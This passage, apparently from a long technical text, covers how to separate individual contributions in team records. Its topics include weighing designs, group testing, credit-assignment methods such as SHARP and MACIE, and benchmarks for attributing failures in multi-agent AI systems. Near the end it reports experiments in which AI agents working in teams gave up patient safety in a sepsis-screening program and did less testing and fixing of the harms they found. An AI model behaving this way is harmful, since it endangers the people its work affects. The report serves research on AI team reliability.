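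Effects of 14 for A, 2 for B, 8 for C and −4 for D fit just as well. The clustering rules them out by assuming that there are only two kinds of agent. Bonhomme's model also sorts economists into types, but it inferred the types from repeated solo articles, and this ring has no solo runs.

Franzmeyer and colleagues prove that maximizing the variance in Exchange Values is equivalent to clustering agents by their individual contributions, but the proof assumes that outcomes are additive. Suppose instead that a pair scores 10 if it has one driver and one navigator, and 0 otherwise. In a large pool with equal numbers of both, drivers and navigators have the same average score, so the method has no basis for separating the two skills.

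Maximizing variance can also produce clusters that reflect only chance. If all four agents in the ring have an effect of 5, and chance alone produced the 16 and the 4, the method still finds the same two clusters. A developer should therefore choose the clusters using one part of the record and estimate their Exchange Values using another.

One-time identities make the problem *degenerate*, because teammates are always tied. Clustering by outcomes then only separates members of high-scoring groups from members of low-scoring ones, so a saboteur with a good partner is grouped with the good agents. Franzmeyer and colleagues avoid this by using records of behavior to cluster agents that acted alike, then calculating each cluster's Exchange Value from all the groups its members joined. If agents that block the doorway repeatedly appear in failed groups with many different partners, the method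 can pick them out without knowing who they are.

Inferring contributions from behavior works only if behavior predicts contribution. Two coding agents may open the same files and run the same tests, while only one writes correct code. Behavior also depends partly on teammates, so a cook who stands still because a partner is in the way looks just like one who does nothing.

### What the imitation experiments found

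Franzmeyer and colleagues used these estimates to choose which agents to imitate, and compared this with imitating all agents or whole high-scoring groups in three settings. In Tragedy of the Commons, agents draw on a shared resource that they can exhaust, and the score measures how well the whole group does. In the StarCraft tasks, agents fight battles as a team. In both, selecting individuals worked better than the alternatives. The third setting was the cooking game Overcooked, where selecting individuals produced the large gain reported at the start.

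The exception was the second kitchen, Coordination Ring, where selecting individuals had no clear advantage over selecting groups. A delivered soup earns 20 points and both averages were below 15, so agents trained either way averaged less than one soup. Selecting individuals may not have helped here because cooks in a ring-shaped corridor have to move in compatible directions. Selecting high-scoring groups keeps compatible cooks together, whereas selecting good individuals can mix cooks who go clockwise with cooks who go counterclockwise.

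The simulated agents are the best test of the estimates, because researchers can run them in as many groups as they like and calculate their contributions directly. Researchers can't do this for the human players in the Overcooked data, so the only check there is whether the agent that imitates the selected players scores well. A good score means the selection was useful overall, but some of the selected players may still have done well only because of their partners.

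The method is therefore more convincing for assembling training data than for evaluating individuals. A trained agent may be slightly worse if a tenth of the selected demonstrations come from mediocre agents, but when an employer makes the same mistake in a tenth of its dismissals, people lose their jobs because of their teammates.

### Wording a report of partial results

A report should put the results that need the fewest assumptions first, so that readers who reject an assumption can still use everything before it. Suppose the four-member record had 100 tasks for each of its three compositions, with tasks assigned at random, and the averages stayed at 10 for AB, 14 for ABC and 17 for ABD. A suitable report would be:

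> The record covers 300 tasks and three teams, and A and B took part in every task. Alongside A and B, D raised the score by 3.0 points more than C did (standard error 0.3), but the record does not show whether this would hold with other teammates. If team size has no effect on the score, A and B together contributed 10.0 points (standard error 0.2). The record cannot show how much of this came from each of them, and adding more tasks with the same teams would not help. If, in addition, contributions are additive and neither A nor B ever lowers the score, each contributed between 0 and about 10.4 points, allowing for chance. The rating software lists A and B at 5.0 points each because its ridge penalty of 0.01 splits their total equally. These ratings should not be used to compare A with B, or to pay, promote or replace either of them.

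## Choosing new team compositions to fill the gaps

A manager or developer who can still form new teams often needs only a few to fill the gaps in a record. Raghavarao studied this problem for weighings, asking which extra readings make every weight estimable and, if possible, keep the errors small. For team records, the null vectors from the rank test show which new teams would help.

### A repair procedure

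A new team rules out a null vector only if its members' entries in that vector do not sum to zero, because otherwise the change the vector describes would leave the team's total the same. In the four-member record, any team with exactly one of A and B meets this condition, but a team of all four does not.

The repair then takes five steps:

1. Compute the null space, as in the rank test.
2. List the feasible teams, leaving out people who cannot meet and agents that cannot run together.
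3. Pick a feasible team whose entries in at least one null vector do not sum to zero (counting the entries for any added columns that apply to it). Add its row and recompute the null space.
4. Repeat until every effect or contrast of interest is identified, or until no feasible team helps.
5. Find other sets of teams that achieve the same, and compare their precision.

Each new team raises the rank by at most one, so the number of new teams needed to identify every effect equals the rank shortfall (the number of unknowns minus the current rank). The order of the additions doesn't matter, because adding a team that raises the rank never prevents later additions from reaching the highest rank the feasible teams allow.

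Some gaps can never be filled because a team member is no longer available. Raghavarao describes an experimenter who plans five weighings of five objects and drops two of the objects after the second weighing. Continuing without them can leave too few independent readings. The same can happen when an employee leaves or a provider withdraws an AI model halfway through a plan, so the first two steps are worth repeating after every departure.

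### Six members seen in two teams

Suppose six members have worked only in teams ABC and DEF. With no baseline, there are six unknown effects and the rank is 2, so four more independent team compositions are needed. Adding BCD, ACE, ABD and ACD identifies every effect.

BCD is ABC with D in A's place, so ABC − BCD gives A's effect minus D's. In the same way, ACD and ABD give the contrasts of B and C with D. Combining these contrasts with the total for ABC gives

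D's effect = (BCD + ACD + ABD − 2ABC)/3.

The effects of A, B and C follow from the contrasts, E's follows from ACE, and F's from DEF.

If trios have an unknown baseline, the same four additions identify every contrast, but they can't identify any of the effects because all the teams are the same size.

Swapping A and D in both teams adds BCD and AEF but raises the rank only from 2 to 3. AEF is DEF with A in D's place, so it repeats the contrast between A and D that BCD already gives. AEF is therefore redundant for identification, although it makes a swap test possible. A manager who always swaps in both teams would need eight new teams instead of four.

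Giving everyone an equal number of appearances can also fail. Each member appears twice in ABD, AEF, BCE and CDF, but the four totals add up to twice the sum of ABC and DEF. One of the four is therefore redundant, and the shortfall is still 1.

A single comparison requires fewer new teams. Adding BCD alone identifies the contrast between A and D. The contrast between A and B requires two new teams, such as ACD and BCD, because no single new team of any size can separate two members of the same trio.

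### Choosing between repairs

Two sets of new teams can both achieve full rank but give estimates that differ greatly in precision. The table gives the variance of each estimated effect, in units of σ², when every team works together once and there is no baseline.

| Teams added to ABC and DEF | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCD, ACE, ABD, ACD | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 2.11 | 4.78 |
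| BCD, ACD, CDE, CDF | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| BCD, ACE, ABD, ACD, ACF | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The first repair leaves F out of all the new teams, so F's estimate accumulates the errors in the other estimates. The second spreads the error more evenly. Adding ACF to the first repair takes only one more run and reduces F's variance from 4.78 to 0.77. Repeating any one of the six earlier teams instead would leave the variance at 3.89 or more.

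To find the best addition without trying each one in full, let M = (X′X)⁻¹ for the current record, c the target and r the candidate team's row, both written as columns. One run of the candidate lowers the target's variance by

σ² × (c′Mr)² / (1 + r′Mr).

In a large two-sided record, we can find useful new compositions by looking for the bottlenecks that Jochmans and Weidner describe. In the earlier record of six AI models in two groups of three, one user connected the groups, and the variance of the contrast between M1 and M6 was 2.03σ². Adding one user who tried both M1 and M6 would lower it to 1.01σ², while adding 100 users who each tried models from only one group would make almost no difference.

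### Weighing designs

A developer who is starting from scratch can choose all the teams for precision. With three runs for A, B and C, solo runs estimate each effect with variance σ². The pairs AB, AC and BC do better, because

A's effect = (AB + AC − BC)/2,

which has variance 3σ²/4. Each pair's outcome contains information about two members but only one draw of luck.

This is a *weighing design*, a type of plan introduced in Hotelling's 1944 paper. In 1946 Mood judged such designs by the size of the joint confidence region for all the weights. Minimizing that region's volume is now called *D-optimality* and is equivalent to maximizing the determinant of X′X.

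Four members can form 15 possible compositions. Pena Pardo and Sarkar searched all 1,365 ways to choose four of these compositions and found that only five are D-optimal. One consists of the four trios and estimates every member's effect with variance 0.78σ². The other four follow the pattern of ABC, AD, BD and CD, which estimates the effects of A, B and C with variance 0.78σ² and that of D with 0.44σ². All five plans are equally good by D-optimality, so a developer who cares most about one member should also compare the individual variances.

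For seven members, the D-optimal plan with seven runs uses teams of four, such as

ABCD, ABEF, ACEG, ADFG, BCFG, BDEG and CDEF.

Each member is in four teams, and each pair of members is together in two. The estimate of A's effect is the sum of the outcomes of the four teams with A minus the sum for the three teams without A, all divided by 4. The variance of this estimate is 7σ²/16, or about 0.44σ², less than half the variance from running each member alone once. Mathematicians know how to build similar plans for 11, 15, 19 and so on, up to at least 663 members.

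Teams of about half the members are generally a good choice. *An Application of the Kiefer-Wolfowitz Equivalence Theorem* (Cheng, 1987) proves that for an odd number n of members, balanced plans with teams of (n + 1)/2 minimize the total variance of the estimated effects among plans with the same number of runs. *D-Optimal Weighing Designs for Four and Five Objects* (Neubauer, Watkins and Zeitlin, 1998) gives the best plans for small groups. With four members and ten runs, one such plan uses each of the six pairs and four trios once. It estimates each effect with variance 0.27σ², compared with an average of about 0.4σ² for ten solo runs.

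These gains depend on additivity, a known baseline and equal noise for all team sizes. If each member instead adds independent noise with variance σ², a pair's outcome has variance 2σ² and a team of four's has 4σ². The three pairs then estimate each effect with variance 1.5σ² and the seven teams of four with 1.75σ², both higher than the σ² from solo runs.

The gains also depend on what a run costs. Seven teams of four require 28 individual appearances. If each appearance costs the same, as may be roughly true for AI agents billed by use, the same budget pays for four solo runs per member, which give a variance of 0.25σ². Weighing designs are most useful when the task or the scoring accounts for most of the cost, or when solo performance is a poor guide to performance in a team.

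The advantage is smaller for contrasts. The three pairs estimate the difference between A and B with variance 2σ², the same as two solo runs. The seven teams of four estimate it with variance σ², even when the baseline is unknown.

A match between two teams is like a weighing on a two-pan balance, because the result measures the difference between the two sides. University of Toronto's *An elegant design due to Hotelling* (2006) lists eight weighings of eight objects. The first puts all eight in one pan, which has no counterpart in sport, but the other seven put four objects against four. Playing those seven as matches would estimate the difference between any two players' contributions with variance σ²/4, where σ² is the variance of luck in one match.

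### Rotation and balanced blocks

Real teams often have a fixed size well below half the group. A *balanced incomplete block design* then gives everyone the same number of appearances and puts every pair of members together equally often. For seven members in trios, start with ABD and move each member one letter along, with A following G:

ABD, BCE, CDF, DEG, AEF, BFG and ACG.

Each member appears three times, and each pair shares a team exactly once. The variance of each effect is 0.444σ², barely above the 0.438σ² for teams of four. The plan needs 21 appearances instead of 28.

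The starting team matters. Rotating ABC instead gives ABC, BCD, CDE and so on, which also puts everyone in three teams. But neighbors meet twice and A and D never meet, so the variance rises to 1.44σ², which is worse than testing each member alone once. With six members, this rotation does not reach full rank, because ABC + DEF, BCD + AEF and CDE + ABF all have the same total.

Exact balance can require many teams. With six members in teams of three, each member meets two teammates per appearance and must meet all five others equally often. That takes at least five appearances each, or ten teams in total. If ten teams are too many, the variance formula can help find a smaller plan that is nearly balanced.

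### Repeats, extra teams and random tasks

A plan with as many runs as effects has no runs left over to estimate σ², so nobody can tell how precise its results are. Repeating some of the teams provides the extra runs needed to estimate σ².

A few repeats give only a rough estimate of the noise. Running each of the seven trios twice gives the noise's standard deviation to within about 27%, and running each five times gives it to within about 13%. The repeats must be independent, so an agent must not reuse stored answers from an earlier run.

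Detecting interactions requires extra compositions. Suppose A and B gain 4 points whenever they work together. The balanced rotation pairs them only in ABD, so the additive model overstates the effects of A, B and D by 1.33 each, even though D plays no part in the interaction. It also understates everyone else's effect by 0.67 each, yet it still fits all seven outcomes perfectly.

Running ABE would reveal the problem, because the additive forecast is 2 points too low. But with one run per team, the standard error of that gap is 1.41σ. If σ is 2, the developer needs about 16 runs of every team before the gap reaches nearly three standard errors. It is therefore best to choose extra teams that test a few suspected interactions.

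The developer should assign tasks to teams at random, however well the teams are chosen. If possible, every team should do the same tasks, so that differences in difficulty cancel from the contrasts between members. Suppose the standard deviation is 8 points for task difficulty and 6 points for luck. The contrast between two members then has a standard error of 10 points if each of the seven trios does a different random task, but 6 points if they all do the same one. People would remember a task they had done before, so repeating tasks works best with AI agents that start each run with no memory of earlier runs.

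### Finding one faulty member with fewer teams

All the plans so far need at least as many teams as members. Fewer teams can be enough if the goal is only to find faults and faults are rare. *Group Testing* (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2019) traces this idea to Robert Dorfman's 1943 proposal to screen US soldiers for syphilis by testing mixed blood samples, where a negative result would clear everyone whose blood was in the mix.

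Suppose at most one of seven members is faulty, and a team fails exactly when it includes that member. If we number the members from 1 to 7 and write the numbers in binary, each binary digit defines a team:

| Team | A (1) | B (2) | C (3) | D (4) | E (5) | F (6) | G (7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACEG (worth 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| BCFG (worth 2) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
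| DEFG (worth 4) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Adding the values of the failing teams gives the number of the faulty member. If ACEG and DEFG fail, the sum is 5, so E, the fifth member, is at fault. If no team fails, no member is at fault. Three teams are enough here because they only have to distinguish these eight possibilities, whereas they could not identify seven additive effects.

T runs that each succeed or fail can distinguish at most 2ᵀ possibilities. Finding one faulty member among 1,000 therefore takes at least 10 runs, and finding both when exactly two are faulty takes at least 19.

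Two conditions describe which sets of teams work when k members may be faulty:

- A membership matrix is *k-separable* if every possible set of k faulty members makes a different set of teams fail. This is the minimum requirement for certainty when exactly k members are faulty. If there may be fewer, all sets of up to k members must differ in this way.
- It is *k-disjunct* if, whichever k members are faulty, every other member is in at least one team without any of them. Anyone in a successful team is then in the clear, and everyone else is faulty.

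The binary plan distinguishes all cases with at most one faulty member, but it is not 1-disjunct. If C is faulty, teams ACEG and BCFG fail. A and B also appear only in failing teams, and we can rule them out only because we assumed a single fault. If A and B are both faulty, the same two teams fail, and we would wrongly identify C as the faulty member.

The balanced rotation of trios is 2-disjunct. Each member is in three teams and shares only one of them with any other member, so two faulty members cannot spoil all three of another member's teams. The rotation can therefore identify up to two faulty members, but it takes seven runs, the same as testing everyone alone. In larger groups, a 2-disjunct plan can take fewer runs than individual testing. By a bound that Aldridge and colleagues give, about 165 teams are enough for 1,000 members.

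If each team can depend on earlier results, we can repeatedly test half of the members that could still be faulty. This finds two faulty members among 1,000 in at most 23 runs, even if we don't know in advance how many are faulty. But Aldridge and colleagues report a proof that once about 37% of the members are faulty, no pooling method that has to be certain needs fewer runs than testing each member individually.

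### Wrong results and joint faults

In the binary plan, each of the eight patterns of success and failure leads to a different conclusion, so a single wrong result always makes the conclusion wrong. If each result is wrong 10% of the time, the plan is right only 73% of the time.

Using the seven teams of four lets the search tolerate one wrong result. If at most one member is faulty, any two possible explanations predict different results for four of the seven teams, so the true explanation still fits best despite the error. In large groups, a 10% error rate limits each run to 0.53 bits of information instead of 1, so any reliable plan needs nearly twice as many runs as the counting argument implies.

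The type of error matters too. A success still shows that no member of the team is faulty if the only errors are teams failing for unrelated reasons, but not if faulty members sometimes perform well. In what Aldridge and colleagues call the *dilution* model, each faulty member goes unnoticed with probability ϑ, so a team with one faulty member succeeds with probability ϑ and a team with two with probability ϑ².

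Faults can also depend on combinations of members. Suppose A and B work well separately but always fail together. No team in the binary plan contains both, so every team succeeds and the clash goes unnoticed. If B and C clash instead, only BCFG fails, and B alone is wrongly identified as faulty. Aldridge and colleagues describe *complex group testing* for such cases, in which certain sets of members cause a failure only when all of them are present. Allowing for either one faulty member or one clashing pair among seven raises the number of possibilities from 8 to 29, so at least five runs are needed.

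A member can also hide another member's fault. If G is an agent that corrects its teammates' errors, all three teams in the binary plan will succeed whoever is faulty, because G is in all of them. In group testing, such members are called *inhibitors*. A developer who suspects an inhibitor is present should make sure every other member also works in some teams without it.

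## Attributing failures and behavior in systems of AI agents

A system of AI agents usually runs as a fixed pipeline, in which the same agents do the same jobs on every task. Suppose model M1 always plans, model M2 always writes the code, and together they solve 60% of tasks. The log contains only one team composition, so it can't be used to identify either model's effect or the difference between their effects.

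Adding more models doesn't help if each one keeps to its own role. If M1 and M3 only plan while M2 and M4 only code, the log is two-sided data. It can show that M1 plans better than M3, but not whether M1 is a better model than M2, because each model is *confounded* with its role, meaning that its contribution can't be separated from the role's effect.

Letting both models fill both roles separates the two:

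| Planner | Coder | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | M2 | 60% |
| M1 | M1 | 70% |
| M2 | M2 | 55% |

M1 is better than M2 by 10 points as a coder and by 5 points as a planner. If these effects add up, M2 planning and M1 coding would solve 65%, so a developer who can afford M1 in only one role should move it to coding. That conclusion could not be drawn from the original log. Running the fourth pair would test the prediction. Swapping the two models without the other runs would show which arrangement is better, but not how good either model is at either job.

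Counts of failures by role have the same weakness. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 220 failures in three agent systems. Roughly half came from agents that browse websites, edit code or otherwise act on the outside world, and 18% to 29% came from planners and coordinators. These counts do not show that the first group used weaker models. Websites and files are unpredictable, so the same pattern could appear even if one model did every job.

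### What reruns and step records add

Besides rerunning a task with different members, developers of AI agents can record every step and restart a run from the middle.

The record needs to include what each agent saw as well as what it wrote. An agent that uses a wrong figure may have misread its source or received the figure from a teammate, and its output looks the same in both cases. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' inputs and the system description from the logs, their method found the right step in 17% of failures, down from 30%, and the right agent in 54%, down from 66%.

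Restarting from the middle also requires restoring everything the agents had changed, as *ReplayRCA* (2026) states. This is easy for files on an isolated computer but impossible for an email that an agent has sent.

The developer then has to decide what replaces an absent agent. Replacing a coding agent with an empty message measures the value of having a coder at all, while replacing it with a cheaper model measures what this coder adds over that model. An empty message may also crash the pipeline, and the measured contribution then includes damage that a sensible redesign would avoid.

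A single rerun is unreliable because agents can succeed on one run and fail on the next with nothing changed. Suppose a failed run, restarted from a certain step without any correction, would succeed 30% of the time. One success after a correction is weak evidence that the correction helped, so the developer should also rerun the uncorrected version as a control. If the correction raises the success rate to 70%, 20 reruns of each version give a gap of 40 percentage points with a standard error of about 14. If it raises the rate only to 40%, the gap reaches twice its standard error only after about 180 reruns of each.

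The last decision is whether to regenerate the later steps or keep them as recorded. Suppose a searcher finds a figure, and a second agent would have looked it up if the searcher had not. If the searcher is removed and the later steps are regenerated, the second agent finds the figure and the team still succeeds, so the searcher's measured contribution is zero. If the later steps are kept, the second agent never searches and the team fails. Keeping the steps therefore measures how much this run relied on the searcher, while regenerating them measures what the team would lose by removing it.

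Keeping a run's later steps unchanged can also make a good correction look useless. If the planner named the wrong file and the coder edited it, correcting the planner's message won't change the result while the coder's old edits remain. *ReCast* (2026), a method for locating errors in agent runs, therefore defines its target by keeping the steps before a correction and re-executing everything from there. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) joins a corrected beginning to the original ending and has a language model simulate the outcome, so the later steps may respond to mistakes that are no longer there.

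Simulation takes fewer resources than a real rerun, but its predictions were often wrong in Lu and colleagues' Minecraft comparison, which is a reason for caution. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) takes the stricter position in its title.

### How SHARP and MACIE assign credit

SHARP, a training method introduced in *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), assigns credit to the agents in a team that answers questions. A planner divides each question into subtasks, and workers complete them with tools such as web search. One language model plays every role under different instructions, so SHARP compares pieces of work rather than models.

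A worker's credit is

result of the full run − result with that worker masked,

where the result is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Masking removes the worker's part and preserves the other agents and their interactions. The planner is never masked. Its credit is proportional to the average of the workers' credits, with negative credits counted as zero. The reward used in training combines this credit with the team's result and a score for valid tool use.

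SHARP is described as based on the Shapley value, but it evaluates only a small part of it. With a planner and three workers, the exact Shapley value requires the values of all 15 non-empty coalitions. SHARP uses four, those of the full team and of the three teams with one worker missing. Its one comparison for each worker, between the full team and the team without that worker, has a weight of only ¼ in that worker's Shapley value.

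The difference is largest when workers duplicate each other. Suppose either of two workers can find the answer, but only with the planner. Masking either worker alone leaves the answer correct, so both workers get zero credit, and therefore the planner does too. The Shapley values would be ⅔ for the planner and ⅙ for each worker.

This rough credit still helped in training. Across four question-answering benchmarks, SHARP averaged 32.6 points, against 30.8 for the best competing method that rewarded only the team's result. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, accuracy was 47.0% without individual credit, 47.6% with credit only for the planner, 48.0% with credit only for workers, and 50.8% with both. Training can tolerate errors in individual credits because it averages over many runs.

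The credits are less suitable for deciding which workers to remove. After training, 13.0% of the workers had positive credit, 4.4% had negative credit, and about 83% had zero. *Who Deserves the Reward?* suggests that much of the zero-credit work could be redundant or neutral. But good work also gets zero credit if the run fails for another reason, because masking a worker cannot make a failed run any worse.

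*MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025) explains the behavior of agents trained in games and simulations by replacing one agent's actions with random ones and simulating how the others would react, using a causal model learned from past runs. The agent's basic score is the average drop in the outcome. MACIE also replaces the actions of two agents at once to measure interactions, and those of all agents but one to estimate what the remaining agent achieves alone.

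| | SHARP | MACIE |
|---|---|---|
| Absent agent | Masked | Acts at random |
| Other agents | Preserved | Reactions simulated |
| Coalitions behind the basic score | Full team, and full team minus one worker | Full team, and full team minus one agent |
| Further coalitions | None | Full team minus two, each agent alone, and an optional random sample for the Shapley value |

MACIE treats an absent agent as one that acts at random, so its Shapley values add up to the team's gain over an entirely random team, not to the team's whole outcome. In one hunting game, replacing a predator's actions with random ones raised the average outcome from 0 to 8.33. That predator did worse than random, though a different baseline could have given it a positive score.

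The evidence for MACIE is limited. The experiments cover 90 short episodes with two or three agents. These teams have only four or eight coalitions, counting the empty one, so running them all would have been simpler than sampling 12 to 15. For a cooperative navigation game, the paper lists all three agents' effects as negative but elsewhere describes the same numbers as improvements over random actions. Five repeats per agent gave stable scores in a simple grid game. In games with more randomness, Weinberg reports a standard deviation above 60% of the mean, so five repeats would leave a standard error above a quarter of the mean.

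### Responsibility for a single failure

*Failure attribution* asks which agent and which step were responsible for one failed run, a question that average contributions cannot answer.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define a *decisive error* as a mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success, with earlier steps unchanged and later ones adjusting to the correction. If several mistakes qualify, they blame the earliest. Chen and colleagues instead look for the earliest step after which every feasible continuation fails. If a later agent is explicitly responsible for catching an error, they attribute the failure to the step where that agent misses it.

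These definitions can blame different agents for the same run. Suppose a team has to calculate a city's population density:

| Step | Agent | Action | Chance of success afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Researcher | Reports the population for the wrong year | 50% |
| 2 | Analyst | Calculates correctly with that figure | 50% |
| 3 | Verifier | Checks the figure against the source and wrongly approves it | 0% |
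| 4 | Writer | Submits the approved answer | 0% |

The researcher finds the right year 60% of the time, the verifier corrects half of all wrong figures, and the other agents make no mistakes. Before step 1, the chance of success is therefore 80%.

The researcher is responsible for the failure under the first definition, because correcting step 1 would have made the run succeed, but the verifier is responsible under the second, because the team could still have recovered until step 3.

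We can also use the last column of the table to divide responsibility. The researcher's mistake lowered the chance of success by 30 percentage points, and the verifier's lowered it by 50. In any failed run, the net drop across all steps equals the chance of success at the start. To estimate the change at each step, we have to rerun the system many times from that step, but we don't have to choose a single culprit.

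These shares don't measure how good the agents are. If the verifier caught 90% of wrong figures, the same trace would assign 6 points to the researcher and 90 to the verifier. If it caught none, the researcher would get all 60 points and the verifier none. A reliable verifier gets most of the blame for its rare misses because the team had good reason to expect it to catch the error. A developer deciding which agent to replace should look at many runs.

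Both definitions also need limits. Under the first, if a correction could replace the researcher's first message with the finished answer, it would rescue almost any run, and the first step would nearly always get the blame. *ReCast* therefore allows only feasible corrections. The second definition can place the blame too late, because a language model might always do something unexpected. If the writer might have rechecked the figure without being asked, failure became inevitable only when the writer submitted the answer. Chen and colleagues' rule about assigned checks avoids blaming the writer in such cases.

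Attribution is also harder when a run contains two separate mistakes. Suppose the population and the area are both wrong, nobody checks either, and the second mistake recurs in every rerun. Correcting only one mistake doesn't prevent the failure, so neither is decisive. Wang and colleagues handle such cases by choosing the correction that reduces the failure most. Under the inevitability definition, the first mistake is responsible, but a developer who fixes only that one still has a failing system.

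### Benchmark results

Zhang and colleagues built Who&When, the first benchmark for failure attribution, from 184 failures in 127 agent systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours labeling each failure with one responsible agent and one step. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and discussed those until they agreed. Chen and colleagues built a newer benchmark, TraceElephant, from 220 failures. It includes the agents' inputs and allows reruns.

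*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest step accuracy on Who&When among the methods it compares. Its method traces how errors spread from step to step or persist in unproductive loops, then has a language model judge which correction would have made the run succeed. On the automatically built systems, three other methods identify the right agent slightly more often, the best of them 68.8% of the time.

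| Benchmark and method | Failures | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best original results | 184 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, hand-built system, Liao and colleagues | 58 | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Who&When, automatically built systems, Liao and colleagues | 126 | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| TraceElephant, full log | 220 | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant, full log and reruns | 220 | 66.7% | 33.3% |

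Across all of Who&When, Liao and colleagues' method identifies the correct agent in 69% of failures and the correct step in 45%. This is a large improvement in about 18 months, but the method still identifies the wrong agent in nearly a third of failures. The main results use GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so these results do not show what the strongest current models can do. Three newer open-weight models did worse with the same method.

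Reruns raised step accuracy on TraceElephant by only 3 points. The method proposes candidates from the log and uses reruns to check them, so an error left out at first may never be tested. The TraceElephant figures in the table are for the method when it is given the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, step accuracy with reruns falls to 27.6%.

Early errors are especially hard to find. For Magentic-One, a system with a coordinator and several specialists, Chen and colleagues' method found 8% of the failure steps in the first third of a run and 52% of those in the last third. A method that misses an early error must attribute the failure to another step, and most of the other steps come later, so agents that act late may get too much of the blame.

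High accuracy can also be misleading. *ReplayRCA* cites Naagarajan and Streif's finding that always naming the last step as the decisive one is correct 67% to 96% of the time on existing sets of failures. This rule's accuracy falls to near chance on failures whose decisive step a rerun can confirm. Anyone reporting accuracy should therefore report this rule's score too.

### One correct label or several

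*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, March 2026) argues that many failures have several valid explanations. In one of its examples, an analyst who expects the agents to start with a web search blames one step, while an analyst who accepts starting with code blames another. If two steps are equally valid answers and the benchmark accepts only one, a perfect judge that picks between them at random will average 50%.

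In and colleagues had three experts independently mark every step they thought had caused the failure in each of 289 logs. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three experts marked 16.2%, exactly two marked 27.8% and only one marked 56.1%. The researchers then ran each language model three times and compared its ranking of steps with the experts' ranking by number of votes. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 for the hand-built system and 0.79 for automatically built ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random guessing. They conclude that earlier benchmarks underestimated how well language models do this task.

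The experts' disagreement is good evidence that a single label leaves something out, but the disagreement probably overstates the problem. The experts could mark as many steps as they liked, so some steps may be small mistakes that only the strictest expert marked. A ranking score also gives partial credit, so 0.79 is not comparable with a step accuracy of 14%.

When Chen and colleagues' annotators each had to choose one agent and one step, they agreed fairly well before any discussion, scoring 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Single labels also make scoring simple and give a developer one place to start. *ReCast* uses only the earliest decisive error as the target for each failure, but states that other steps may also contain errors.

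*ReplayRCA* avoids the disagreement by counting a diagnosis as right if its correction makes the agent succeed in a rerun. Several diagnoses can then be right, and nobody has to agree on which is best. This works well for deciding what to repair, but it doesn't settle who was responsible, because correcting either the researcher or the verifier would have made the run above succeed. A benchmark for responsibility still has to choose a definition of it, and a single label is reasonable once it has.

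### Agents that check less in teams

Even a correct diagnosis only describes how an agent behaved in one team, and the same model may behave differently in another. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of nine: a manager and eight coders who each built one part of a program. Every agent in a team used the same Claude model, and the researchers repeated the experiment with five Claude models.

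In one task, the program had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Catching 27 of the 28 sepsis cases among the 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the program could not meet both goals and the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

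The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, and about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member leaves a shared problem to someone else. With Mythos Preview, teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program, to discover that it harmed patients, or to try to fix the harm after discovering it. The researchers counted a behavior if any agent in the run showed it. This should have favored the teams, which had nine chances instead of one.

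Across the five models, the single agent's average advantage was 24 points. Among runs with the same record of testing, discovery and attempted fixes, the advantage shrank to 4 points. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because runs in which agents tested the program may have differed in other ways. The language model that labeled the behaviors also had access to each run's outcome, although it had to support its labels with quotations.

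Changing the instructions gives stronger evidence. The team's score rose by 26 points when the manager had to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program and let that coder edit any file. A written safety specification from the manager raised the score by 15 points, and the two changes together raised it by 32. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help.

These teams had the same number of agents and the same models as the original ones. In a log that lists only the models, all the teams would appear to be repeats of one composition, even though their average scores differ by up to 32 points. The log therefore needs to include each agent's responsibilities, and agents with different responsibilities may need separate columns in the membership matrix.

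A model's gap on one task doesn't predict its gap on another. In a second experiment, agents built a news recommender that had to limit misinformation while attracting views. Mythos Preview now had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. Testing, discovery and fixing consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7, so diffusion of responsibility is a less convincing explanation here.

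The experiments also did not test teams that mix different models, so they cannot show whether a careful model stays careful when a different model manages it, or whether it would make its teammates more careful. Solo runs are a poor substitute, since the single agents here checked work that the same models did not check in teams. Before moving an agent to a new team, a developer should run the new team several times and check whether any agent tests the finished product.

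## Separating the human's part from the AI's in joint work

The rank test showed that records pairing one human with one AI on every task cannot be used to determine how much each contributed to the result.

Solo results can fill this gap if people contribute to joint work what they achieve alone. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) tested this assumption with data on 667 people who answered questions alone and then with an AI model. Solo ability only moderately predicted joint ability.

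### The ChatBench data

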